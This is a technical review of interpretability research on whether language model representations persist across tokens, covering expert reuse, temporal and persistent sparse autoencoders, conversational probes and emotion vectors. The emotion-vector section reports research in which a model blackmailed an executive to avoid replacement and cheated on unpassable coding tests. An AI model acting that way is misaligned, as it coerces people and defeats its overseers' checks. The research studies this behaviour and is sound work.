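Active nodes are easiest to count in models whose activation function sets many activations to exactly zero, because any nonzero value can then count as active. Using this definition, *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) recorded which tokens activated each neuron in the lower half of models of several sizes. In the largest models, a substantial share of neurons had at least 95 per cent of their activity on just one to five tokens. After such a neuron activates, it will usually be inactive at the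 next token, since texts rarely contain two of its tokens in a row. But these neurons are inactive most of the time, so they may make up only a small part of the active set at any one token. The active sets at successive tokens could still overlap heavily because of neurons that respond to many tokens.

Some neurons stay active over a stretch of text. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) averaged activations over 1,000 texts that start to repeat themselves, and found neurons in Gemma-2B whose average activation kept rising as the repetition continued. This continuity comes from the input, since the same tokens keep recurring. The neurons could also go inactive at some points in individual texts without this showing in the average.

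Engineers have measured overlap more directly in mixture-of-experts models, by recording which experts the router chooses at each token. They do this because a computer with little fast memory has to load experts from slower storage, which takes less time if successive tokens use the same ones. *In-depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading* (2025) cites a finding that, in Mixtral 8x7B, the chance that a token goes to the same expert as the previous token is sometimes close to 30 per cent. A random choice among the eight experts in each layer would give 12.5 per cent. *Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading* (2023) observed that some experts are active in runs of two to four tokens, while others are used repeatedly with gaps in between.

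*Cacheable by Design?* (Suram, 2026) recorded the router's choices in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each of its 48 layers. The test texts contained 8,000 tokens each of prose, code, mathematics and medical writing. On average, 44.4 per cent of the experts active at one token were also active at the next. Successive tokens therefore shared about 3.6 of their eight experts, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.29.

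Suram gives the chance level as 22.3 per cent. It would be 8/128, or 6.25 per cent, if all experts were used equally, so the higher figure presumably allows for some experts being used much more than others. About half of the experts handled 95 per cent of the traffic. The router's reuse rate of 44.4 per cent is about twice the adjusted chance level, which is the fairer comparison, and about seven times the unadjusted one. The runs are also short. If an expert were equally likely to continue at every token, an average run would last 1/(1 − 0.444), or 1.8 tokens.

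A simulation by Suram shows more clearly how much of the reuse depends on recent use. In one layer, on code, a memory holding the 17 most recently used experts contained 65.9 per cent of the experts that the router selected, compared with 59.2 per cent for a memory holding a fixed set of 17. Most of the benefit therefore came from steady preferences over the whole text, and recent use added only about seven percentage points. These preferences depend on the kind of text. The experts used for code had a similarity of only 0.11 to 0.16 with those used for the other three kinds, which had similarities of 0.33 to 0.42 with one another. *MELINOE* (2026) likewise reports that models have preferred experts for each sequence, and uses fine-tuning to strengthen the preference.

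Suram also tried to increase the overlap by training a small model, with 137 million parameters, using an extra penalty. The penalty was lower when the router gave the same experts high probability at successive tokens. The overlap rose from about 0.32 to 0.63, but the model failed Suram's test because perplexity rose by 2.1 to 3.1 per cent and the limit was 1 per cent. Still, the quality of the predictions changed little for such a large increase in overlap. The overlap evidently depends on how the router was trained as well as on how long the content lasts.

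*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) allows for some turnover by measuring switches against a pool of experts larger than the number active at once. A switch counts only when the router selects an expert outside the pool. Suppose the pool is {1, 2, 3, 4} and the router selects {1, 2}, then {3, 4}, then {2, 5}. The first two selections share no experts, but only the third counts as a switch, because expert 5 is outside the pool. Such a pool resembles an assembly defined as a limited pool from which different members fire at different times.

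Even perfect reuse of experts from token to token would be weak evidence that the same neurons stay active. An expert contains many neurons, and two tokens can pass through the same expert while activating different ones. Tigges and colleagues could remove more than nine tenths of the activations in the chosen experts with little loss in performance, so the neurons that matter could differ widely between two tokens that share an expert.

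### How much of a state earlier tokens can explain

Whole states can be similar even if the sets of active nodes differ. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, asked how much of the state at one token could be rebuilt from the states at earlier tokens. They studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other documents. For each state **x**, they found the closest weighted sum of the earlier states, **c**, and calculated

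share explained = Σ_d Var(c_d) / Σ_d Var(x_d),

where the sums run over the dimensions of the state and the variances are taken over many texts. With the preceding 500 tokens, the share reached up to 80 per cent.

The figure of 80 per cent is high, but 500 states can explain part of almost any other state. It therefore has to be compared with a baseline, which Lubana and colleagues plot alongside it. Gemma's states have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would on average explain 500/2,304, or 22 per cent, of a state whose variance was spread evenly. In real models the variance is far from even, and nearly any set of earlier states would cover a dominant direction like the one Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2.

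A weighted sum can also subtract one state from another. Suppose the two earlier states are (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), and the current state is (0, 1, 0). The current state is exactly half the difference between the earlier ones, so they explain all of it. Yet its cosine similarities to them are only 0.32 and −0.32, and the large first component they shared is gone. A high share explained therefore means that the current state can be built by combining earlier states, even if no single pattern persisted.

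Lubana and colleagues also found that states become more varied as a text goes on. To measure this, they scaled every state to length 1, took pairs of states **x** and **x′** from the same position in different texts, and calculated

effective dimension = 1 / average of (x · x′)².

If the states are spread evenly over *k* perpendicular directions, the average is 1/*k* and the effective dimension is *k*. The effective dimension rose steadily with position in both models, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

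They interpret the rise as a sign that later states contain more information and need more concepts to describe them. The measure does not establish this, though it is plausible because a later token has more context to draw on. If there were 100 equally common topics, each with its own perpendicular direction, and each text activated only its own topic, the effective dimension would be 100 even though every state contained a single feature. The measure reflects variety across texts, which can grow without any increase in the number of features active at one token.

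### Why active features can switch

A standard SAE processes each token by itself. Lubana and colleagues describe this as an assumption that features are independent over time, and the reason lies in the training loss. The loss adds up an error and a sparsity penalty for every token. In Bayesian terms, minimising such a sum is the same as looking for the most probable features, given the states and a prior expectation about which features are likely. Adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

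P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T)).

Here z_t is the list of feature activations at token t, R is the penalty and λ sets its weight. Because the product has a separate factor for each token, it treats activations at different tokens as independent. The factors all have the same form, so the SAE's expected sparsity is the same at the start of a text as at the end. A feature that is active at tokens 1, 2 and 3 receives the same penalty as one that is active at tokens 1, 50 and 300.

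Features found this way can still persist, because the prior is only a starting expectation and the states can override it. But the loss does not reward consistency, so if two descriptions of a state are about equally good, it does not favor the one the SAE used at the previous token.

A stricter result in the same paper concerns SAEs with a tight limit on the number of active features. Suppose the states near a given state can vary in *m* independent ways, and the SAE may use only *K* features at a time, with *K* smaller than *m*. The proof assumes that the SAE uses the same *K* features for every state in the neighbourhood, and derives a contradiction:

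1. With a fixed set of *K* features, the decoder's outputs can vary in at most *K* independent ways.
2. The states vary in *m* ways, which is more than *K*, so some of their variation is missing from the outputs.
3. The reconstruction error therefore cannot be low throughout the neighbourhood. If the error is in fact low, the set of active features must change somewhere within it.

The simplest case has two dimensions and one active feature. A feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the states (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1) exactly, but the closest it can get to (1.1, 0.9) is (1, 1). To get closer, the SAE has to switch to another feature, even though the state has moved only 0.14 from (1, 1).

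The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. Within a small enough neighbourhood, even a fixed reconstruction has little error, so the SAE gains little by switching unless the differences between states are large compared with its existing error. The SAEs in studies of Gemma-2-2B typically leave about a quarter of the variance unexplained. The theorem also depends on how many ways a state can vary locally, which is a different quantity from the effective dimension across texts. Still, the theorem is another reason to check apparent switches against the state itself.

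Lubana and colleagues' own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, drops the assumption of independence for part of the state. An attention module compares the current state with the earlier ones and predicts as much of it as possible from them. An ordinary sparse code then describes what remains, so that

x_t = predictable part + novel part.

The predictable part changed slowly. In 50 short stories with marked events, it was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. The researchers also separated slow from fast changes in Gemma's states and compared each with the codes, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow changes, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37. They scored higher against the fast changes, at 0.54.

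Some of this smoothness comes from the method, because a prediction that averages over many earlier tokens will change slowly whatever the network does. The apparent importance of the predictable part also depends on the measure. It made up 74 to 81 per cent of the reconstruction by length but explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance, while the novel part explained 64 to 66 per cent. The measures differ because length includes constant components, which variance ignores. If a state alternates between (10, 1) and (10, −1), its first component makes up nearly all of its length and none of its variance. Much of the predictable part may be constant in this way.

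One experiment tested whether the predictable part affects behaviour. Gemma read a sequence of words from a random walk on a three-by-three grid, where each square had its own word. After enough words, its predictions followed the grid, although nobody had described the grid to it. The researchers then replaced the representation at the last token with one for a different square. When they edited the predictable part, the predictions shifted towards the new square's neighbours for four of the nine squares. Edits based on ordinary SAE features had essentially no such effect. This is a modest success, but it is causal evidence about information that Gemma could only have got from the sequence.

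### Persistent sparse autoencoders

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured persistence for individual features. They began with ordinary SAEs trained on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. When a feature became active, they followed the state's weighted sum along that feature's direction, p = d · x, over the next tokens, which avoids the SAE's sparsity rule. Their measure of persistence after τ tokens is

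R(τ) = (average of p, τ tokens after the feature was active − overall average of p) / (average of p when the feature is active − overall average of p).

Suppose p averages 1 over all text and 5 at tokens where the feature is active. If its average ten tokens later is 2, then R(10) = (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. R would be 1 if the whole increase remained and 0 if none of it did. Without subtracting the overall average, a direction that is always strongly present would look persistent. R does not measure whether the direction keeps its meaning, which can change or even reverse during a conversation.

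As a control, Luo and colleagues built shuffled documents by joining sentences from different sources, so each sentence stayed intact but the subject kept changing. R fell much faster in these documents than in natural ones. They fitted the decline with a power law, τ^(−β), with β about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled ones. On these curves, R at 64 tokens is about 26 per cent of its value at one token in natural text, but only 2 to 3 per cent in shuffled text. In natural documents, R was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens, the longest distance they tested.

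The control rules out the explanation that features last only because words within a sentence belong together. It also counts against the idea that the network keeps a feature active regardless of what follows. The model could still attend to the earlier sentences in a shuffled document, yet the features faded. The new sentences may not have triggered retrieval of the old subject, or the persistence in natural documents may have come from the later text itself.

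Luo and colleagues then asked whether earlier feature activations contain information that an ordinary SAE misses. Adding back a weighted copy of the activations from one token earlier removed 0.4 to 0.9 per cent of the reconstruction error. Activations from shuffled documents gave no improvement. So the effect is real but very small, which makes sense if the current state already contains most of what has persisted.

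Their new design, the Persistent SAE, gives each feature a memory. The encoder first computes sparse activations **a** for the current token, much as an ordinary SAE does. Each feature then updates its own running state:

h(t) = λ h(t−1) + (1 − λ) a(t).

The decoder rebuilds the network's state from **h** instead of **a**. Each feature has its own λ, between 0 and 0.999, which training adjusts along with the other weights solely to reduce the reconstruction error. With λ = 0, h depends only on the current activation. With λ = 0.9, an activation of 1 after a long inactive period raises h to 0.1, and h falls to 0.09 and 0.081 at the next two tokens if the feature is inactive again. If the activation stays at 1, h gradually rises to 1, so a slow feature needs repeated activation to become strong.

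The half-life, the number of tokens after which half of a contribution remains, follows from setting λⁿ = 0.5:

n = ln 0.5 / ln λ.

| λ | Where it occurs | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Median feature in Pythia-160M | 0.3 |
| 0.34 | Median feature in Pythia-12B | 0.6 |
| 0.70 | Slowest example listed for Pythia-160M | 2 |
| 0.90 | For comparison | 7 |
| 0.92 | Slowest example listed for Gemma-2-2B | 8 |
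| 0.999 | Highest value that the design allows | 693 |

All but a small minority of features were fast. A half-life of 0.3 tokens means that only 13 per cent of a contribution remains at the next token. Slow features tended to respond to subjects such as cosmology or ethnic conflict, and fast ones to particular strings, such as a line of code or the phrase "all of". Fast features were relatively more active at nouns, and slow ones at punctuation and conjunctions. The distribution of λ hardly depended on its starting values or on the length of the training sequences. Across ten models, the median λ tended to rise with model size. These checks suggest that λ reflects a property of the activations rather than an accident of training.

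But λ measures the memory that the SAE needs, which can be much shorter than the time a representation persists in the network. If a subject is present in the network's state at each of 200 successive tokens, the encoder can detect it afresh every time, so the SAE needs no memory of it and λ can be close to zero. This would explain how R can stay above zero for hundreds of tokens while the typical half-life is less than one token. Still, features with a higher λ also had a higher R.

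The running state gives the closest numerical parallel to Reser's partial updating. At each token, about half of the state's total activity in Pythia, and about two thirds in Gemma, was carried over from the previous token, and new activations supplied the rest. However, the running state was added to the SAE and the language model has no such state, so the carry-over does not show that the model itself works this way.

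Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a slow feature's state is also smooth partly by construction. They scored the largest jumps between neighbouring tokens, where a lower score means smoother. In Gemma, the states of slow features scored 0.03, but the activations that fed those states scored 0.26, which is rougher than the 0.14 for ordinary SAE features. In a sequence made of sentences on four subjects, the similarity between slow features' states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects, but the similarity between the underlying activations was only 0.03 higher.

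The slow features still helped identify what a text was about. Luo and colleagues joined passages on different subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and trained probes to identify the subject at each token. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes using the slowest 0.5 per cent of features in Gemma scored 0.79, compared with 0.54 for the same number of random features and 0.83 for all features. The method found these informative features without using subject labels. In a case study of monitoring AI agents, a warning signal also stayed readable for longer in slow features than in fast ones.

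In the same paper, the researchers averaged all of an ordinary SAE's features over time with λ fixed at 0.9, and the subject score rose from 0.79 to 0.91, higher than for the Persistent SAE. This ruined the reconstruction, but it made the subject easier to read because an average over several tokens on one subject removes much of what is specific to each word. Averaging could give the same benefit in a network that recomputed every feature from scratch at each token, so a readable running average is not evidence that the network itself keeps one.

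Luo and colleagues also studied groups of features. They counted how often features were active within 16 tokens of each other and gave each feature eight partners, the features that appeared near it most often compared with chance. Some of the resulting groups had clear topics, such as sports, clinical studies and family. They then followed a passage with a new document, either on the same subject or on a different one. A feature's partners were more active when the subject continued, and this difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The difference was smaller for the feature itself and absent for random features with similar rates of activity and similar λ.

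The group therefore indicated the subject more steadily than a single member did, as expected if a topic corresponds to an ensemble whose active members vary. But the later passage was a new document in both conditions, and the conditions differed in the subject of that passage. The experiment therefore shows that the group responds reliably to a subject, but not whether earlier activity helped to sustain the group. The groups also contributed little to reconstruction. When the researchers let past features predict other features, links to partners helped less than links to features with similar directions. Most of what the past adds to the reconstruction lies along each feature's own direction.

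### Rewarding agreement between adjacent tokens

Temporal SAEs approach the problem from the opposite side. Instead of giving features a memory, Bhalla and colleagues reserved 20 per cent of the features for "high-level" content and rewarded them for being similar at adjacent tokens. The main part of the added loss is

−log [ exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}) / Σ_j exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}⁽ʲ⁾) ],

where z_t holds the high-level features at token t, s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the previous tokens of all the text samples in the training batch, including its own. A second term does the same in the other direction. With two samples, suppose a token has a similarity of 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the other sample's. The loss is then 0.37. If all the features were constant, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The SAE therefore can't satisfy the loss with features that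 never change. It needs features that are steady within a text and differ between texts.

Bhalla and colleagues tested Temporal SAEs with probes that predicted three kinds of label from Gemma's features on MMLU questions: the subject of the question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than ordinary SAEs on the first two, with little or no loss on the third, and their reconstruction was about as good. Their high-level features were also smoother, scoring 0.10 compared with 0.13 to 0.14 for ordinary SAEs, but their low-level features were rougher, at 0.15. Over all features, the Temporal SAE scored 0.13, no better than one of the two ordinary designs, so the training had mostly sorted slow and fast content into separate groups.

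The choice of tokens to compare affected what the features represented. In Pythia, when the loss compared each token with a random one from up to about 25 tokens back, probes became 11 percentage points better at identifying which question a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech. Replacing the contrast between texts with a simple penalty on change lowered accuracy by 7 points for the subject and 10 points for the question.

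One objection is that methods that reward persistence will find it. Luo and colleagues make a version of this objection, arguing that researchers should not decide in advance which features will be slow. They also report that R did not clearly separate the high-level group from the low-level group, so membership of the high-level group is a poor guide to how long a direction stays present in the network's state.

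After training, a Temporal SAE encodes each token using only the network's state at that token. So if one of its features is active at 100 successive tokens, the information must be readable from each of those 100 states separately. A Persistent SAE doesn't guarantee this, because its running state could stay high after the network's state had changed. Temporal SAEs can therefore show that a network contains steady information, but not what share of its representations are steady, because their training selects for steady ones.

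In one test, Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Most of the strongest features changed at the boundaries, but some continued into later, unrelated texts. The researchers suggest that the model may have retained earlier context. That would be more interesting than persistence within a text, where the words keep supplying the same subject. However, a feature for formal or scientific language might respond to the mathematics question anyway. Running the mathematics question without the biology question and comparing the same feature would test this.

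### Three explanations and the controls that separate them

A representation could stay similar over many tokens for three reasons. The network may hold the activity, or attention may retrieve the information, as with the chatbot's memory for the name Ana. The later text may also stay on the same subject and activate the representation by itself. In an article about whales, for example, words such as "fin" and "ocean" could activate a whale feature in every paragraph even if the network ignored the previous ones.

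The explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the context, the attention links or the feature itself. In the table, a text activates the feature near the beginning, and the experimenter measures it late in the same text.

| Control | If activity is held | If attention retrieves it | If the later text supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the later text and change the beginning | Feature changes | Feature changes | Feature stays |
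| Block attention from the later text to the beginning | Feature stays | Feature disappears | Feature stays |
| Silence the feature at the tokens in between | Feature disappears | Feature returns | Feature returns |

An ordinary transformer cannot hold activity from one token to the next, so the column for held activity applies only to brains and recurrent networks.

The first control works best when the later text is neutral. A researcher could put the same paragraph about the weather after an article on whales and after an article on tax law, and compare the states at each word of that paragraph. Because the paragraph is identical in both cases, any difference in the states must have come through attention. This resembles the experiments that "pinged" monkeys' working memory with an irrelevant picture. Luo and colleagues' shuffled documents change the later text along with the context.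 They therefore show that persistence depends on a continuous document, but not whether continuity affects the feature through attention or through the words themselves.

Blocking attention takes more care, because information can travel in stages. Token 100 may read from token 5, and token 500 may then read from token 100. Blocking only the direct link from token 500 to token 5 would leave the feature in place, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the later text had supplied it. The experimenter therefore has to block every later token from reading the beginning, at every layer. Similarly, if the feature is silenced in between and does not return, attention may have been passing it along in stages instead of reading it from the beginning each time. Blocking many links can also damage the model in general, so the experimenter should also block the same number of unrelated links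 for comparison, as Sharma and colleagues did with a single link in their bracket experiments.

In most real texts, attention and the later words will both contribute, so it is useful to measure how much each adds. Suppose the whale feature has an average strength of 0.5 over all text and 4 in the last paragraph of the article. If its strength is 3 when the same paragraph follows an unrelated article, the paragraph's own words account for 2.5 of the 3.5 units above average, and the earlier paragraphs account for the remaining 1.

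## Probing representations over a conversation

Comparing a whale feature's strength after two different articles makes sense only if the feature's direction represents the same thing in both contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for a direction that seemed to represent whether an answer is factually correct.

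### A factuality probe that reverses

Lampinen and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", have the same answer in any conversation. The others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). A language model wrote the questions and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became correct, and the researchers filtered the results by hand. This made "yes" the correct answer about half the time, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word.

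For every question, they gave Gemma both answers in turn and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This shows how the model represents an answer even if it would never give that answer itself. They trained a probe on 90 per cent of the generic questions to score correct answers high and incorrect ones low, and then calculated

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q and a⁻ is the incorrect one. Suppose the probe gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of −1 on the qualia question, where the researchers count "No" as correct. The question then adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 1.5, it adds −2.5, and the probe ranks the two answers the wrong way round.

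The first probe failed after a three-turn conversation in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model then gave two wrong answers, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Afterwards, the margin on new science questions was negative, and a similar probe for ethical questions also reversed. The first probe may have learned to detect the answer that the model was supposed to give, which is normally the correct one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day conversation. This probe had to find a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers even when the model is giving the opposite of its normal answers.

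They then replayed two longer conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma's own answers, in per cent.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
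|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The second probe's margin also stayed roughly the same for generic questions and became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The pattern was similar in every layer where the probe could reliably detect factuality, and when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed weaker reversals, and a 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

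Reversals could also happen within a single message. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one copy claimed to be conscious and the other denied it, and the margin swung back and forth as they took turns. When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its own replies about chakras, the margin on that topic moved only partway back and did not become positive. Stories changed the margin much less than conversations did. It hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious.

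### Did the representation change?

The direction may have represented factual correctness at first and something else later in the conversation. Or the probe may never have measured factuality, and instead found a direction for something that coincided with it in the training examples. The opposite-day control rules out only one such coincidence.

Suppose the direction represents what the current speaker would sincerely assert. In an ordinary setting, the speaker would assert the correct answer. On opposite day, the speaker knows the truth but is playing a game, so the direction would still separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In the chakras conversation, the speaker sincerely believes in chakras but knows that sound can't cross a vacuum, so only the answers about chakras would reverse. The margin would also shift with each speaker in the argument. It would hardly change during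 a story, because a storyteller need not believe the story. This hypothesis fits all of these results without requiring the direction's meaning to change.

This second reading is the better supported of the two, although the evidence is limited to two main conversations. Lampinen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, attributing the reversals to the role the model is playing and not to a change in its knowledge. The model may still represent factual correctness in some other direction. To look for one, researchers could train a probe on many conversations whose speakers sincerely hold false beliefs about science. If this probe still separated true answers from false ones in new conversations, that would show the first two probes had found the wrong direction.

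On either reading, a probe score that means "true" at the start of a conversation can mean "false" later on, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the probe as a lie detector. The margin doesn't capture the whole problem, because it compares the two answers to each question and leaves out any shift they share. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of correct and incorrect answers both drifted towards "non-factual", so a monitor with a fixed threshold could also have rejected some correct answers.

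In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues tested effects on behaviour. They found a direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction to the model's state made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "No" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, adding it had roughly the same effect as with no earlier conversation.

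The effect of a direction can therefore reverse, but a reversal does not prove that the direction's meaning has changed. On opposite day, a model that represents "the correct answer is yes" should say "no", and something similar may have happened after the chakras conversation. The direction in this experiment also came from a different token than the factuality probe's direction, so the experiment does not show whether Gemma uses the probe's direction.

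### Emotions at the current token

A person who has had bad news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, so a language model might represent a character's mood throughout a conversation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They began with 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels the emotion but the text never names it. The vector for emotion e is

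v_e = m_e − m̄,

where m_e is the average residual stream over that emotion's stories, from the fiftieth token onwards, and m̄ is the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which the model's states vary in emotionally neutral dialogues. The result is a direction for each emotion, which gives a reading at every token.

These directions responded to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking 1,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol. When Sofroniew and colleagues increased the dose to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" reading rose in the later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

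Adding a vector to the model's state changed what the model did. In one test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5 per cent of the state's average length, raised this to 72 per cent, while adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when the researchers subtracted a larger amount of the "desperate" vector, and in about 70 per cent when they added it. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail less common, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

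The researchers kept adding the vector throughout the scenario, so these experiments show that the directions influence behaviour while they are present, but not that an emotion would last.

Without this help, the readings changed quickly. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a suitable reply would express, such as an angry complaint that calls for a calm answer. The readings at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon after "Assistant", where the reply begins. The readings at the colon also correlated more strongly with the emotion in the reply (0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (0.59). The vectors mostly tracked the emotion that mattered for the next few words.

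The directions represented the emotions of whoever was speaking, rather than those of a particular character. In dialogues where the two speakers' emotions varied independently, the direction for the user's fear during the user's turn was nearly the same as the direction for the assistant's fear during the assistant's turn. A second set of directions, nearly perpendicular to the first, represented the emotions of whoever was not speaking. A steady reading for "afraid" across two turns could mean that the user has calmed down and the assistant has become afraid. If the user stays afraid, the representation of that fear moves to a different direction when the assistant starts to speak. In this case, whether the direction stays the same does not reliably show whether a character's mood lasted.

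Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting mood. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes open, sometimes hidden, and sometimes unrelated to the topic. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The result doesn't rule out a lasting mood, which they note could exist in a form that a linear probe can't read.

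### How attention can restore a mood

A model can behave as if a character had a continuing mood without representing that mood at every token. In another prompt, a user writes that things in their marriage have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words either way, which separates the effect of the earlier context from that of the later text. In the early layers, the "happy" readings during the party description were almost the same between the two versions. In the late layers, the difference became small over most of the description but was large again at the colon before the reply.

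Since the later words were identical, the difference must have come through attention. At the colon, where the model prepares a reply, an attention head can retrieve what the model computed about the marriage at the word "hard". If the head gives 60 per cent of its attention to a token whose value contributes 5 units along the "sad" direction, and the rest to tokens that contribute nothing, it adds 3 units in that direction to the residual stream. Readings at the tokens in between can be close to zero, as in the example of the chatbot that remembers Ana's name.

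An attention head can fetch only what lower layers have already computed at the earlier position, which fits the finding that context shows up mainly in late layers. A similar pattern appeared in sentences about two people with different emotions. When the text referred back to one of them, the representation of that person's emotion grew stronger again in the later layers, while the other's stayed weak.

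Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that repeated retrieval of this kind may explain why an assistant seems to have a consistent mood. The party example shows that emotional context carries across neutral text, but not which tokens the heads read from, or whether they retrieve a stored mood or just the facts behind it. The model might retrieve only the fact that the marriage was in trouble, and its later layers could infer sadness from that each time. Blocking attention to the word "hard", but not to the rest of the prompt, would be a first step towards distinguishing these possibilities.

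### How the Jacobian lens works

With probes and emotion vectors, researchers find only what they have decided to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead asked which words a model's internal state disposes it to say, now or later. They took the idea of a workspace from a theory of consciousness in which most of the brain's processing is specialised and unconscious, and a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. The 16-direction swaps that Shi and colleagues reviewed come from this study.

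Its main tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at the same token or a later one. Each entry gives the average effect that a small change in one number at layer ℓ has on one number in the final state. The average runs over many positions in 1,000 texts. To read a state h, they calculated

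lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn a final state into a score for every token. The norm function rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

A state that represents a spider makes "8" more likely in a question about legs, and might make "silk" more likely in a question about webs. Averaging over many contexts tends to cancel these particular effects, leaving a general tendency to say "spider".

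The lens also gives each token its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the workspace as the part of a state that can be written as a positively weighted sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. This part accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's states. Dehaene and Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that Claude's workspace directions run through ordinary neurons that also carry other information, rather than a dedicated population of units. Their theory predicts specialised workspace neurons in the brain. A search for a separate group of co-active nodes would therefore probably miss Claude's workspace.

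### From spiders to ants

One prompt begins "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the lens at middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the state's "spider" and "ant" coordinates at every token, and the answer changed to "6".

To see how the swap works, suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the state is (5, 1, 2). The two coordinates are 5 and 1. Exchanging them gives (1, 5, 2), and the third number, which may represent something else entirely, stays the same. Real lens directions are not perpendicular, so the general formula is

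h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h,

where the columns of V are the two directions, V⁺ is a matrix that works out how much of each is in the state, and σ exchanges the two amounts.

Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept in 70 per cent of cases. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answers, so the model seems to have used the animal to find the number. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "spider" direction contained a little of "8" and the swap changed the answer directly.

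Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed most of the workspace. At every token, over a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest lens directions, leaving out any for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Multiple-choice exams, judgements of sentiment and finding answers in a given passage were nearly unaffected. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working, because it could then read the intermediate results back from the text.

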